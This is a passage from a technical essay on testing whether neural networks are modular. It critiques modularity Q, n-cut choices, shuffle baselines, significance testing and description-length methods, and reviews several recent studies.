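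We don't know in advance which edges run between modules, so Berry and colleagues infer this from short loops. For each edge, they take all the edges that share an endpoint with it and compute the fraction of their total weight that belongs to edges on a three- or four-edge loop with it. This fraction becomes the edge's new weight. Edges inside a dense group lie on many short loops and keep most of their weight, while an edge between groups loses most of it. The procedure can run several times.

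On a ring of 1,000 five-node cliques, the search found 108 groups with the original weights, 263 after one round of reweighting, and all 1,000 after five rounds.

This success probably won't carry over to neural networks. In a chain of fully connected layers with at least two neurons each, any two edges that share a neuron lie on a loop of four edges. Every edge would get a new weight of exactly 1, so the first round would erase everything training had put into the weights. Even if random pruning leaves only 10% of the connections between layers of 256 neurons, more than 90% of the edge pairs that share a neuron still lie on such a loop.

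Running the search again inside each group is simpler. In the ring of 30 cliques, each pair becomes a separate network with 21 edges, and dividing it into two cliques scores 0.45, so the second search finds them. Dividing a single clique can't raise its score above zero, so the search stops at the individual cliques.

When groups are less tidy, a search that splits them whenever the score rises may not stop. Even a random group has a positive Q*, so the search will keep finding meaningless divisions. The HQcut algorithm therefore splits a group only if its Q is significantly higher than that of random networks with the same degrees. Berry and colleagues report that HQcut is often more accurate than its competitors, though its stopping point is somewhat arbitrary.

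Splitting the groups again also assumes that the first search only merged modules. If it broke up some large modules too, an analyst would have to rejoin some groups and divide others without knowing which.

### High scores for the wrong groups

Maximizing ordinary Q can by itself break up large groups. *Bad Communities with High Modularity* (Kehagias and Pitsoulis, 2012) constructs extreme examples. One graph has six unconnected chains, three with 3 nodes each and three with 300 nodes each. The natural partition makes each chain its own group, so no edges run between groups. Yet Q is only 0.671, because each long chain has about a third of the total degree.

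They then numbered the nodes and cut them into blocks of 30, ignoring where one chain ends and the next begins, so some blocks contain nodes from unconnected chains. This partition scores 0.934. The two partitions have little in common, since fewer than 10% of the node pairs grouped together by at least one of them are grouped together by both.

Each cut in a long chain puts one edge between modules and greatly reduces the expected share of edges within them, just as each cut in a deep network puts one weight matrix between modules. Dividing a chain of 300 nodes is arguably reasonable, because the chain isn't much of a module. But this doesn't justify grouping nodes that have no connection to each other, and a partition that does so scores close to 1.

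*A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) takes a milder view, treating the resolution limit and the existence of many different partitions with similar scores as reasons for careful interpretation rather than defects that make Q useless. This seems fair if a study uses Q* only to compare a network with its baseline. It is less reassuring if the study also interprets the individual groups, since those may be the wrong size even when the search finds the partition with the highest Q.

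### The number of groups in the n-cut

The n-cut also has a scale, because the analyst must choose the number of groups, k, although it has no formula like √(L/2). If we ask for 12 groups, some modules must share a group in a network with 30 modules, and some must be split in a network with five.

Filan and colleagues used 12 groups in their main experiments and repeated some of them with 4, 7 and 10. The average n-cut of pruned MNIST networks was 2.000 with four groups, 4.556 with seven, 7.137 with ten and 8.880 with 12. These increases say nothing about modularity, because adding a group adds another term to the sum. Dividing by k gives the chance that an edge end leads out of a randomly chosen group:

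| Groups | MNIST | Its shuffles | MNIST with dropout | Its shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.460 | 0.510 |
| 7 | 0.651 | 0.673 | 0.603 | 0.673 |
| 10 | 0.714 | 0.740 | 0.669 | 0.742 |
| 12 | 0.740 | 0.765 | 0.696 | 0.771 |

The trained networks have the lower average in every row, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of 12. The size of the effect does depend on k. Without dropout, the difference between trained and shuffled networks is about 0.01 with four groups and 0.02 to 0.03 with the others. With four groups, only seven of the ten MNIST networks trained without dropout scored below all their shuffles, compared with all ten when Filan and colleagues used seven or ten groups. (With two groups, the depth of the network probably decides the result.)

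Nobody has a well-founded rule for choosing k, the number of groups. *Identification of Natural Modularity*, a forum post from a 2022 research programme, proposes a rule that doesn't require a preferred size. It calls k a "natural module number" if exactly one partition into k groups has the lowest n-cut.

The post's example is a deck of cards, with an edge between any two cards of the same suit or value. There is one best way to divide the deck into four groups, by suit, and one best way to divide it into 13, by value. But there are three equally good ways to divide it into two, because hearts can go with any of the other three suits. The natural numbers of groups are therefore 4 and 13, along with the trivial 1 and 52.

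The rule also works on the ring of 30 cliques, where Q fails. The ring has one best division into 30 groups, but two ways to pair up neighbouring cliques and 15 ways to cut it in half. This result depends on perfect symmetry. If we delete one of the joining edges, the ring becomes a chain with a single best cut in the middle, and 2 counts as natural too. In a neural network the weights are all slightly different, so exact ties hardly ever occur and almost every k would count as natural. To address this, the post suggests treating nearly equal n-cuts as ties if the partitions differ a lot, but it doesn't settle how to measure the closeness of the n-cuts or the difference between the partitions.

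In a comment on the post, Filan suggested that the n-cut divided by k is already "sort of natural and scale-free", since it is the average share of a group's edge ends that lead out of the group. Dividing by k makes the numbers easier to interpret but doesn't determine which k to use. For the deck of cards, the result is 0.8 for the 13 values, 0.2 for the four suits, 0.13 for two pairs of suits and 0 for the whole deck. For the ring, it is 0.091 for single cliques, 0.045 for pairs and 0.006 for two halves. In both cases, the result is lowest when everything is in a single group, which leaves the network undivided.

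For now, the practical choice is to report results for several values of k. Each needs its own baseline, because the shuffles' scores also change with k.

### Comparing networks of different sizes

Q with k groups can't exceed 1 − 1/k, so two equally modular networks can have very different scores. If each part is a group, a network made of two equal, disconnected parts has a Q of 0.5, and one made of ten such parts has a Q of 0.9. Neither network has any connections between its modules, so the difference in score reflects only the number of modules.

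Networks with more modules therefore tend to score higher, and larger networks have room for more of them. Good and colleagues show that if we keep adding modules of the same kind to a network, Q* usually approaches 1. The ring of five-node cliques shows how this happens:

| Cliques in the ring | Cliques per group in the best partition | Q* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.809 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.888 |
| 90 | 3 | 0.936 |
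| 1,000 | 10 | 0.981 |

The cliques and their connections are the same in all four rings. If each clique stayed in its own group, Q could never exceed 0.909, because one edge in 11 joins two cliques. Because of the resolution limit, maximizing Q merges cliques, and Q can then pass 0.909 because the edges between merged cliques count as internal. A very high score in a very large network can therefore be partly due to the resolution limit. Good and colleagues suggest similar caution about the score of 0.984 that Louvain reached on the web graph of 118 million pages. They advise against comparing detailed values of Q across networks or plotting Q against network size.

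This makes some comparisons between neural networks unreliable. A network with wider layers may have a higher Q* than a narrow one only because it has more groups. Pruning removes edges, which lowers the size at which the search starts to merge modules, so the groups found before and after pruning may differ even if the underlying modules are the same.

Using the same k for every network doesn't make n-cuts comparable either. With 12 groups, the average group has 16 channels in the small convolutional networks of Filan and colleagues, about 150 neurons in their standard MNIST network, and about 350 channels in VGG-16. A module of 20 channels could have its own group in the small convolutional networks, but in VGG-16 it would almost certainly share a group with hundreds of other channels. A fairer comparison would choose k for each network so that the average group size is similar, and compare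 each network with shuffled versions of itself.

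## Testing significance and stating what the test shows

Comparing a trained network with its shuffles produces one trained score and a list of baseline scores. The next step is to work out how often chance alone would produce a score as good as the trained one:

1. Generate n baseline networks, such as layerwise shuffles of the trained network.
2. Search each one for its best partition and record the score.
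3. Count r, the number of baseline networks that score at least as well as the trained network.
4. Compute p = (r + 1)/(n + 1).

If the trained network were no different from its baseline networks, it would be equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of ranking at least as high as it did. The 1s in the formula count the trained network itself. Without them, a network that scored higher than all 50 of its shuffles would get a p-value of zero, which can't be justified with only 50 shuffles.

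The smallest possible p-value therefore depends on the number of shuffles. It is 1/51 = 0.0196 for 50 shuffles and 1/321 = 0.0031 for 320. Filan and colleagues used 50 in most of their experiments, so they count the networks with p < 0.02 in their tables. Fifty shuffles also give only a rough estimate of p. A network with a true p-value of 0.05 has an 8% chance of scoring better than all 50 shuffles, but practically no chance of scoring better than all 320.

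The test is one-sided, so a network that scores worse than all its shuffles gets a p-value of 1. Calling that "not significant" hides clear evidence that the network is less modular than its shuffles.

### The Z-score

All networks that score as more modular than every one of their shuffled versions get the same p-value, however large the difference. The Z-score measures the size of that difference. It is the trained network's score minus the mean score of the shuffled networks, divided by the standard deviation of the shuffled networks' scores. For n-cuts, a negative Z-score means the trained network is more modular than its baseline.

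The unpruned MNIST networks of Filan and colleagues average 10.024, and their shuffles average 10.165 with a standard deviation of 0.035, so Z is about −4. For the pruned networks with dropout, Z is (8.350 − 9.247)/0.039 = −23. The p-value is 0.0196 for both.

Converting Z into a much smaller p-value requires assuming that the baseline scores follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, a Z of −4 or lower has a probability of about 0.00003, but 50 shuffles provide almost no information about events that rare. Without the assumption, a general inequality guarantees only that the probability is at most 1/(1 + Z²), which is 0.059 for a Z of −4 and 0.002 for a Z of −23.

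The assumption that shuffled scores are normally distributed can fail, as it does for Inception-V3, one of the ImageNet networks. Its Z is −4.6, and under a normal distribution about two shuffles in a million would score that low. Yet one of its 100 shuffles scored at least as well as the trained network, which gives a p-value of 0.02. It is safer to report Z as a distance from the shuffled mean and take the p-value from the trained network's rank among the shuffles.

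### Repeated training runs

Adding shuffles makes the result more precise for one set of trained weights, but it doesn't show whether training the same architecture again would give the same result. A claim about a training method needs several training runs. Five runs with 50 shuffles each count as five pieces of evidence, not 250.

If training had no effect, each run would have a 1 in 51 chance of beating all its shuffles. The chances for five independent runs are:

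| Runs that beat all 50 shuffles | Probability by chance |
|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 0.094 |
| At least 2 of 5 | 0.0037 |
| At least 3 of 5 | 0.00007 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.000000003 |

One success in five is weak evidence, while five in five is overwhelming. The unpruned MNIST networks with L2 regularisation had one success in five but were less modular than their shuffles on average, so reporting only the successful run would have reversed the conclusion.

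Comparisons between two training methods should also treat each run as one data point. The result for each run should be the gap between the network's n-cut and those of its own shuffles, since raw n-cuts can be misleading. With five runs of each method, there are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten results belong to the first method. If all five results from one method are better than all five from the other, the one-sided p-value is 1/252 = 0.004, regardless of how many shuffles each network had.

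The ImageNet networks have no repeated runs at all, so those results are about six particular networks.

### Correcting for many tests

A study with many tests will get some significant results by chance. Filan and colleagues' main experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 covered 42 combinations of network, dataset and training method, with five runs each. About four of the 210 networks would be expected to beat all their shuffles by chance. Adding up the tables gives 70, so chance doesn't explain the overall pattern, though it may explain an isolated success.

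The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. No result can pass if the corrected threshold is below the smallest p-value the shuffles can produce, so the number of shuffles limits how many tests a study can run. With a threshold of 0.05 and 50 shuffles, three tests are already too many, because 0.05/3 = 0.0167 is below the minimum p-value of 0.0196. With 320 shuffles, a study can run at most 16 tests.

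The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × (its rank)/m, and counts that result and all those before it as significant. Even with this method, none of the 70 successes would be significant if we treated the 210 networks as separate tests. The 70th p-value would have to be at most 0.05 × 70/210 = 0.0167, and 50 shuffles can't produce a value that low. With 100 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value would be 0.0099, and all 70 would be significant if they still beat every shuffle.

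Combining the runs before correcting avoids much of this problem. Hod and colleagues average the p-values of five runs, compare the result with the average of five random numbers between 0 and 1, and then apply Benjamini-Hochberg across their experiments. Five p-values of 0.0196 combine to a p-value below one in ten million, but one such value and four of 0.5 combine to about 0.23, so a single lucky run can't make the result significant.

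### Significance and size

A tiny difference can be highly significant, as the ImageNet networks show. This table divides the gap in n-cut by the 12 groups. The result is the drop in the chance that an edge end leads out of a randomly chosen group:

| Network | Trained | Shuffles (standard deviation) | Z | Gap per edge end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 (0.019) | −22 | 0.034 |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 (0.043) | −8 | 0.027 |
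| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 (0.28) | −2 | 0.051 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 (0.001) | −57 | 0.005 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 (0.001) | −60 | 0.005 |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 (0.007) | −5 | 0.003 |

ResNet-50 lies about 60 standard deviations below its shuffles, but the difference is small. An edge end leads out of its group 34.4% of the time in the trained network and 34.9% of the time in the shuffles, a gap of only 0.005 per edge end. ResNet-18 lies only about two standard deviations below its shuffles, yet its gap is ten times as large. ResNet-50 therefore ranks first by Z and ResNet-18 last, even though ResNet-18 has the largest gap of all the networks.

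The difference comes from how much the shuffled networks' scores vary. A large network's score averages over millions of weights, so its shuffles can have nearly identical scores, and then almost any departure from randomness is significant. The spread of 0.28 for ResNet-18 is surprisingly wide. Clustering was less stable on the ImageNet networks, so the search may have found quite different kinds of partition in different shuffles.

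The Z of −60 is imprecise. A standard deviation printed as 0.001 could be anything from 0.0005 to 0.0015, so Z could be between about −40 and −120.

For comparison, the gap per edge end is 0.025 for pruned MNIST networks, 0.075 with dropout, and 0.29 for the networks that started with built-in modules. By this standard, ResNet-50 is hardly more modular than its shuffles, even though its p-value is 0.01. A study should report the gap along with the p-value, and give the raw scores, the spread and the number of shuffles so that readers can check both.

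Tests of the groups' function need the same care. Hod and colleagues disabled groups of neurons and compared the damage with that from disabling 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. They combined the rankings into a Fisher statistic, the average of −log(p) over the groups, which is about 0.98 by chance. They also reported an effect measure, which is 1 if a typical group matters as much as a random one and 1.05 if it matters about 10% more.

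The two measures sometimes disagreed, because a few very low p-values can dominate the Fisher statistic. Suppose 10 of 25 groups matter more than all their random counterparts and the other 15 matter less than all of theirs. The Fisher statistic is then 1.49, with a p-value of about 0.014, even though most groups matter less than their random counterparts. A significant Fisher statistic therefore shows that some groups are unusual, but the effect measure is needed to describe the typical group.

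### Random partitions are the wrong comparison

A test that needs less computation keeps the trained network and randomises the partition. McDiarmid and Skerman prove that a random partition has a negative expected Q, and they warn that comparing against random partitions is likely to give false positives.

Li and Qi (2019), in *Asymptotic distribution of modularity in networks*, turn it into a formal test. Their null hypothesis, free labelling, assigns each node to a group at random, with the group sizes of the observed partition as probabilities. For a large graph with L edges of weight 1, in which no node has too many of the edges, Q then follows a normal distribution with

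mean = −(1 − s₂) × (sum of squared degrees)/(4L²)

variance ≈ (s₂ + s₂² − 2s₃)/L

where s₂ and s₃ are the sums of the squares and cubes of the groups' shares of the nodes. The normal distribution was a poor fit in their example with six nodes but a good one with 24.

When the test is applied to the two groups into which the karate club actually split, Q is 0.372, compared with an expected value of −0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.048, so Z is 8.2. This is a fair use of the test because the split came from a quarrel between members, not from a search for a high Q.

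But the test is not valid if the partition came from a search. The earlier random graph with 200 nodes and 400 edges has a Q of about 0.49 for its best partition into seven equal groups. By the formulas above, free labelling gives a mean of −0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.0175. Z is therefore about 28, far higher than for the real split in the karate club, even though the random graph has no modules.

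Li and Qi acknowledge that the test "will almost always reject the null hypothesis" when the partition comes close to the maximum Q. For a neural network, free labelling could test groups defined without using the weights, such as neurons that respond to the same class of image, but not the output of Louvain or spectral clustering.

*Modularity maximization considered harmful* (Peixoto, 2021) compares the error to data dredging, in which a researcher tries many patterns and reports the best one as if it were the only one tried. Searching every baseline network in the same way corrects the p-value for this, because each baseline score is then also the best of many tries.

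### Formulas for large networks

Shuffling and searching a very large network many times can take too much computation, so a formula for the baseline distribution would help. Ma and Barnett (2020), in *The Asymptotic Distribution of Modularity in Weighted Signed Networks*, derive one for graphs with positive and negative edges. They split the nodes into two groups by the signs of their entries in the weight matrix's leading eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue. Their score is the weight inside the groups minus the weight between them. Unlike free labelling, the formula accounts for the partition having come from the data.

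One null model gives every pair of nodes an independent, normally distributed weight with a mean of zero. If we subtract a term that depends on the eigenvector from the score and divide the result by the number of nodes, its distribution approaches a normal distribution very slowly as the network grows. A test that should reject 5% of structureless networks rejects 2.1% of those with 50 nodes and only 2.8% of those with 5,000. A correction for finite size raises these rates to 8.1% and 5.3%.

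The corrected test is less reliable when the weights are very skewed. With exponentially distributed weights, rescaled to have the right mean and variance, it wrongly rejects the null hypothesis for 19% of networks with 50 nodes, 9.6% with 500 and 6.2% with 5,000.

This formula doesn't fit the usual weight graph, which has no negative edges and no connections between distant layers. It is better suited to signed correlations between the neurons of one layer, if the null hypothesis is that the neurons are independent. Even then it needs many samples. Ma and Barnett got a false positive rate of 4.7% for 200 units using about 566,000 samples. They caution that the formula may fail for covariance matrices when the number of samples only grows in proportion to the number of units.

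*On inference for modularity statistics in structured networks* (Mitra, Prasad and Cape, 2024) derives normal distributions for three variants of Q in networks that have groups. These distributions can help test whether two such networks differ, but they don't provide a baseline without modules. For weight graphs, shuffling remains the practical choice.

### A significant score doesn't make the groups significant

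Peixoto also objects to the correct version of the test, which searches every baseline network. The post *Significant community structure via statistical tests?* starts with a random graph and adds a few edges so that six nodes form a clique. Such a clique is very unlikely to arise by chance. The graph's Q* is significantly higher than in random graphs with the same numbers of nodes and edges, so the test correctly rejects the null model.

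The best partition roughly recovers the clique, but it also divides the rest of the graph, where the edges are purely random, into seven spurious groups. A p-value for Q* therefore supports the claim that the network differs from the null model, but not that the groups in the best partition are real. According to the post, other features, such as extra triangles, can also raise Q without creating any groups.

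In the shuffle tests on neural networks, a search for 12 groups always returns 12. The n-cut may be significantly low even if only one small set of neurons is tightly connected and the rest of the weights are in random order. The five-out-of-five results of Filan and colleagues show that training arranges the weights in a way that shuffling destroys, but they don't validate any particular group.

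One check is to remove the group with the smallest share of outgoing weight and test the remaining network against new shuffles. In Peixoto's example, removing the clique would leave an ordinary random graph, so the significance should disappear. Li and Qi also mention two earlier methods for judging individual groups. One compares each group with what a similar random graph would produce, and the other resamples the network many times to find the nodes in each group that nearly always stay together.

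### Choosing groups by description length

Peixoto prefers instead to fit a model of how the network arose. A stochastic block model assigns each node to a group, and the probability that two nodes share an edge depends only on their groups. With a single group, this is an ordinary random graph. The analyst then determines how many groups the data justify.

One way to choose a partition is by description length, the number of bits needed to write down the groups plus the number needed to write down the network once the groups are known. Adding groups makes the network easier to describe but takes more bits to describe the groups. The best partition has the shortest total.

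A simplified calculation shows how this prevents dredging. A network of 20 nodes in two cliques of ten, joined by one edge, has 91 edges. With a single group, we need 8 bits for the number of edges and 186 to specify which of the 190 possible edges exist, or 193 in total after rounding. With two groups, we need 20 bits to assign the nodes, 18 for the numbers of edges inside and between the groups, and 7 to specify the joining edge.

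Now take a random graph with the same numbers of nodes and edges, and suppose a search finds two halves with 30 edges inside each and 31 between them. Assigning the nodes and counting the edges takes as many bits as before, but specifying the edges now takes 162:

| Graph | Q of the two groups | Bits with one group | Bits with two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cliques joined by an edge | 0.489 | 193 | 44 |
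| Random graph | 0.159 | 193 | 200 |

Maximising Q would select the split in both graphs, since a single group scores zero, whereas minimising description length selects it only for the cliques. In Peixoto's six-node example, a related method separates the clique and leaves the other nodes in one group. The same approach can also avoid the resolution limit. Peixoto reports that in an artificial network with 30 groups, maximising Q found 18 and a block model found all 30.

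Block models also rely on assumptions. A basic one treats all the nodes in a group as interchangeable and places each edge independently. If a network has other structure, the model may add groups to account for it. To analyze trained weights, the analyst needs a version for weighted edges and has to choose a distribution for the weights.

Layers are a more serious problem. A general block model groups nodes that connect to the rest of the network in the same way, as neurons in one layer do, so it would probably recover the layers, which we already know. A version restricted to densely connected groups could instead return runs of consecutive layers. The model would have to include the layers from the start to find the kind of modules people want.

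No method works best on every network. *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* (2018) cites a theorem showing that any method that does better on some inputs must do worse on others, and compares when 16 methods find too many groups or too few. Description length is still the better tool for deciding whether a group reflects more than chance, as long as the block model describes the network reasonably well.

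### Replies in defence of modularity

Defenders of other methods reply that people divide networks for different reasons. In *Different approaches to community detection* (2017), Rosvall, Delvenne and colleagues argue that the right algorithm depends on the purpose, and that comparing algorithms on one kind of benchmark can mislead. *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* (2016) calls the variety of definitions "a strength", because networks that arise in different ways needn't follow the same structural principles.

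Zamani Esfahlani and colleagues defend maximising Q as an exploratory tool for brain networks. Researchers can replace its null model with one that fits their hypothesis and study the set of high-scoring partitions instead of trusting a single one.

Peixoto accepts that some uses are purely descriptive. In a review of descriptive and inferential methods, Peixoto (2021) proposes asking whether the conclusions would be less useful if the network turned out to be completely random. An engineer who wants to spread a neural network over several chips with little traffic between them can answer no, because a partition with a low n-cut reduces the traffic even if the low score arose by chance.

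Most claims in interpretability would not hold if the network's weights were in random order. These include the claim that training organised the neurons into modules and the claim that each group can be studied as a separate mechanism. A flexible null model helps with the first claim because it can rule out more explanations for a high modularity score. It doesn't help much with the second because the search for modules still returns groups in any network.

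In Peixoto's survey of 263 real networks, maximising Q found a similar number of groups in each network and in a randomised version with the same degrees, which suggests that the groups can contain a lot of noise. The number of groups in a best partition is therefore weak evidence about how many modules a network has, even if the network's Q* is significant.

### Rewiring until the groups dissolve

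Another approach measures how much random change the groups can survive. Silva, Albeshri and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness modularity in complex networks*, proceed as follows:

1. Rewire each edge with probability x, choosing its new ends at random from all the nodes.
2. Fit a block model by description length and note whether it finds only one group.
3. Repeat this for 25 rewired copies, and compute the share with only one group.
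4. Increase x from 0 to 1 and plot the share at each value.

Robustness modularity is the area above the curve. If the groups remain in every copy until 60% of the edges have moved, and then disappear from all of them, the score is 0.6. A random graph scores zero, so the measure has a natural zero point that Q* lacks.

The score can miss weak groups. Silva and colleagues tested networks with four built-in groups and ten edges per node. The score fell to zero once about 40% of a node's edges led outside its group, even though 75% would lead outside in a random graph. The score also depends mainly on the strongest group, since the curve can't reach 1 while any group survives. In a random graph with an added clique, the score was fairly low when the clique had 1% of the nodes but substantial when it had 5%.

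Robustness modularity had almost no relation to ordinary Q* across the real and artificial networks (a rank correlation of −0.12). Subtracting the average Q* of randomised networks with the same degrees raised the correlation to 0.63. This difference also correlated closely (0.88) with the share of the description length that groups save. These results give some support to reporting the difference from a baseline, but they don't validate the groups themselves. The differences are probably slightly too large, because Q* was the best of 100 Louvain runs for each real network but the best of only ten for each randomised one.

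The method would need changes for a neural network, because moving edges between arbitrary nodes destroys the layers, and a general block model might never return a single group while the layers remain. A simpler version would shuffle a growing share of the entries within each weight matrix, recording the n-cut at each step, until every matrix was fully shuffled. The curve would show how much shuffling it takes to remove the trained network's advantage in n-cut over the fully shuffled network.

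## Judging published claims that networks become modular

Most claims that neural networks become modular rest on other graphs, scores and baselines than those of Filan and colleagues. Four studies from 2025 set out to produce modular networks or to check whether ordinary ones are modular:

- Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, add noise that grows with a neuron's activity.
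- Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, penalise two halves of a network for carrying the same information.
- Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, give each neuron a position in space that training can change.
- Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, look for clusters in ordinary networks, then train networks to have them.

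The table compares these with two older studies and one from 2026.

| Study | Graph | Score and search | Compared with | Main result | Strongest claim the design supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | Neurons of one layer, joined by similarity of incoming weights | Gap between eigenvalues, no search for a partition | Networks trained with other noise or penalties | Four clusters with activity-dependent noise, none with constant noise | On a task with four separate parts, this noise separates the connections for each part |
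| Tomoda and colleagues | Absolute recurrent weights | Q of two groups fixed in advance | Networks trained without the penalty | 0.088 against −0.005 | The penalty slightly separates the two chosen groups |
| Mészáros and colleagues | Recurrent weights of 128 neurons | Q, not normalised | Networks without positions; a random matrix for the pruned networks | Under strong regularisation, Q is highest with a cost on long connections | Raw Q rises with this cost |
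| Golechha and colleagues | Squared weights of one matrix | Share of weight inside clusters, spectral clustering | Random clusters | 0.6 against 0.5 | The clusters found in ordinary networks are far from separate |
| *The Communication Map of a Transformer* | Attention heads of GPT-2 | Q, Louvain | Other runs of the same search | 0.283 | The groups are fairly stable |
| *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity* | Connections of small evolved networks | Q*, approximate search | Evolution without a connection cost | 0.42 against 0.18 | A connection cost raises raw Q* |
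| Lange and colleagues | Units of one layer, joined by similarity | Q*, spectral start and random moves | 100 untrained networks per architecture | Q* rises most with dropout | Dropout makes the similarities between units more clustered |

### Noise that grows with activity

Qian and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. A network could do this with four separate channels, but it could also mix the inputs in early layers and unmix them later.

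Their method scores each layer separately. They scale each neuron's incoming weights to length 1, take absolute values and compute how similar each pair of neurons is. They then compute the eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian, the matrix used in spectral clustering. Four disconnected clusters give four eigenvalues of 0, with the rest near 1, so a large gap after the fourth eigenvalue indicates four clusters. Scoring layers separately removes the depth effect, but scaling the incoming weights removes only part of the effect of rescaling ReLU units. If a unit's incoming weights are 10 times larger and its outgoing weights 10 times smaller, its own layer's score stays the same, but the next layer's score can change because the connections from that unit count for less when neurons in the next layer are compared.

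The networks formed four clusters when the variance of the noise was proportional to a neuron's activity or to its square. They didn't when the variance was constant. Qian and colleagues explain the difference by working out how much error the noise causes. For a neuron with activity h, the expected squared error it adds to the next layer's input is

σ² × |h|^α × (sum of the squared outgoing weights)

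where σ sets the strength of the noise and α is 0 for constant noise, 1 for noise proportional to activity in variance, and 2 for noise proportional to its square. With α = 0, activity drops out and only an L2 penalty remains. Mixing the channels by a rotation doesn't change that penalty, so training has no reason to keep them apart. With α above 0, a neuron that responds to several inputs is active more often and costs more. Training with this expression as a penalty, without any noise, also produced four clusters.

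Comparing training methods is the right design for a claim about a training method. But the comparison includes no shuffled networks, and in the first layer sparsity alone could produce the result. Suppose each of the 32 neurons keeps one of its four incoming weights, chosen at random. Neurons with the same input are then identical and neurons with different inputs share no inputs, so the layer scores as four perfect clusters. The plot of modularity against noise strength uses this first layer, so it shows that neurons become selective for one input, which is weaker than showing that channels run through the network.

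The later layers are harder to explain this way. If each neuron kept one random input out of 32, there would be about 20 clusters instead of four. If each kept eight random inputs, the number it would have in four equal channels, 93% of pairs of neurons would share an input and the clusters would merge. Four clean clusters in these layers are therefore good evidence of channels. Shuffling each neuron's incoming weights in these layers and checking that the clusters in successive layers line up would confirm it.

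The best evidence comes from changing the task. When the task required mixing two of the inputs before applying the functions, the first layer had three clusters and later layers had four. When it required mixing two of the outputs instead, the network kept four channels until the last layer. Sparsity wouldn't explain why the mixing appears where the task requires it.

Qian and colleagues also found clusters with dropout, and their formula suggests why. When dropout switches off a neuron with probability p, its output h falls to zero, so the average squared change is ph². Dropout is therefore a form of noise with α = 2. This could partly explain why dropout widened the gap between trained and shuffled networks in the experiments of Filan and colleagues. It isn't the full explanation, since classifying digits has no obvious division into separate inputs.

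The L1 result is less informative. Qian and colleagues report that L1 made their networks so sparse that the eigenvalues became unstable. If a neuron has no incoming weights, its weight vector can't be scaled to length 1. The lack of a clear gap between eigenvalues therefore isn't evidence that L1 prevents modules.

### Two groups chosen before training

Tomoda and colleagues used recurrent networks, which feed their neurons' outputs back into the network at the next time step. Any two neurons can be connected, so there are no layers to create a depth effect. Before training, they divided the neurons into two equal groups and added a penalty on the mutual information between the groups, which measures how much one group's activity reveals about the other's. The two tasks were to remember two independent bits and to separate two chaotic signals that had been added together.

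They computed Q for these two groups without searching for a better partition, which could have raised the score by fitting chance patterns. The expected score without modules is therefore close to zero. It is slightly negative because a neuron has no connection to itself. For 40 neurons with equal weights between all pairs, a split into two halves scores −0.013. The correlation graphs of their 40-neuron networks averaged −0.016 without the penalty, which is about what we would expect without modules.

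With the penalty, the score for the recurrent weights was 0.114 on the memory task. On the signal task it was 0.088, compared with −0.0048 without the penalty. The difference is highly significant, but the modules are weak. If the two groups have equal total degree, they would score 0.5 when fully separate, and a score of 0.088 means that 59% of the weight lies inside the groups, compared with about half by chance.

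The average score on the memory task also obscures two kinds of outcome, since ten of the 20 runs scored below 0.1. In the failed run that Tomoda and colleagues examine, training had almost eliminated the connections of one group, and the other group did both parts of the task. Noise made the cut-off group's activity more random, so that activity carried less information about the other group. This satisfies the penalty without creating two modules. Q is correctly low in this case. If one group has only 5% of the total degree, for example, Q can't exceed 1 − (0.05² + 0.95²) = 0.095, even with no connections between the groups.

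Without L2 regularisation, the weight score on the signal task fell from 0.088 to 0.013, but the score for the activity correlation graph stayed at about 0.38. Anyone who had scored only correlations would have found strong modules in networks whose weights were barely divided.

Tomoda and colleagues also conclude that functional modularity is stronger than structural modularity and appears earlier. The first claim is doubtful because it compares raw scores from two different kinds of graph. The second has better support, since the correlation score rose first on both tasks. However, the penalty acts directly on activity, so it isn't surprising that activity changes before the weights do. The memory-task curves also come only from the ten runs that ended with clear modules.

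With the penalty, the paper's search on the correlation graphs recovered the two chosen groups almost perfectly. The normalised mutual information, which is 1 for identical partitions, was 0.926 with the penalty and 0.018 without it. Running the same search on the weights would also be useful, with a baseline that shuffles the recurrent matrix while keeping each neuron's degree. That search should cover the whole network, because the score uses only one of the three recurrent weight matrices in the networks for the signal task. It leaves out the two that control how quickly neurons update and what they forget.

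### Neurons with positions

In the networks of Mészáros and colleagues, neurons communicate by brief spikes, which take longer to reach more distant neurons. Training adjusts the neurons' positions as well as their weights. The networks learn to recognise spoken digits, and each result is an average over 20 random seeds.

They use a null model for some of their measures. They divide the clustering coefficient, which measures how often connected neurons form triangles, by its value in networks with shuffled weights, and they do the same for path length. They also compare the total wiring with the least and most possible, but they make no such correction to the modularity score, Q.

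Q kept rising as an L1 penalty that was heavier for long connections grew stronger. This claim most needs a baseline, because L1 also makes the weights sparser. By Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula, 128 neurons with ordinary random weights between all pairs have a Q* of about 0.06. If only one pair in ten stays connected, at random and with equal weights, Q* is about 0.26. The penalty could therefore raise Q about fourfold without organising the neurons into modules.

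The distance cost produced a higher Q than plain L1, and sparsity alone may not explain the difference. But the normalised clustering coefficient was higher for plain L1. The rankings could differ because of the null model, or because the clustering coefficient measures triangles while Q measures modules. Computing Q for the shuffled networks would show which, and would take little work because the clustering measure already requires those shuffles.

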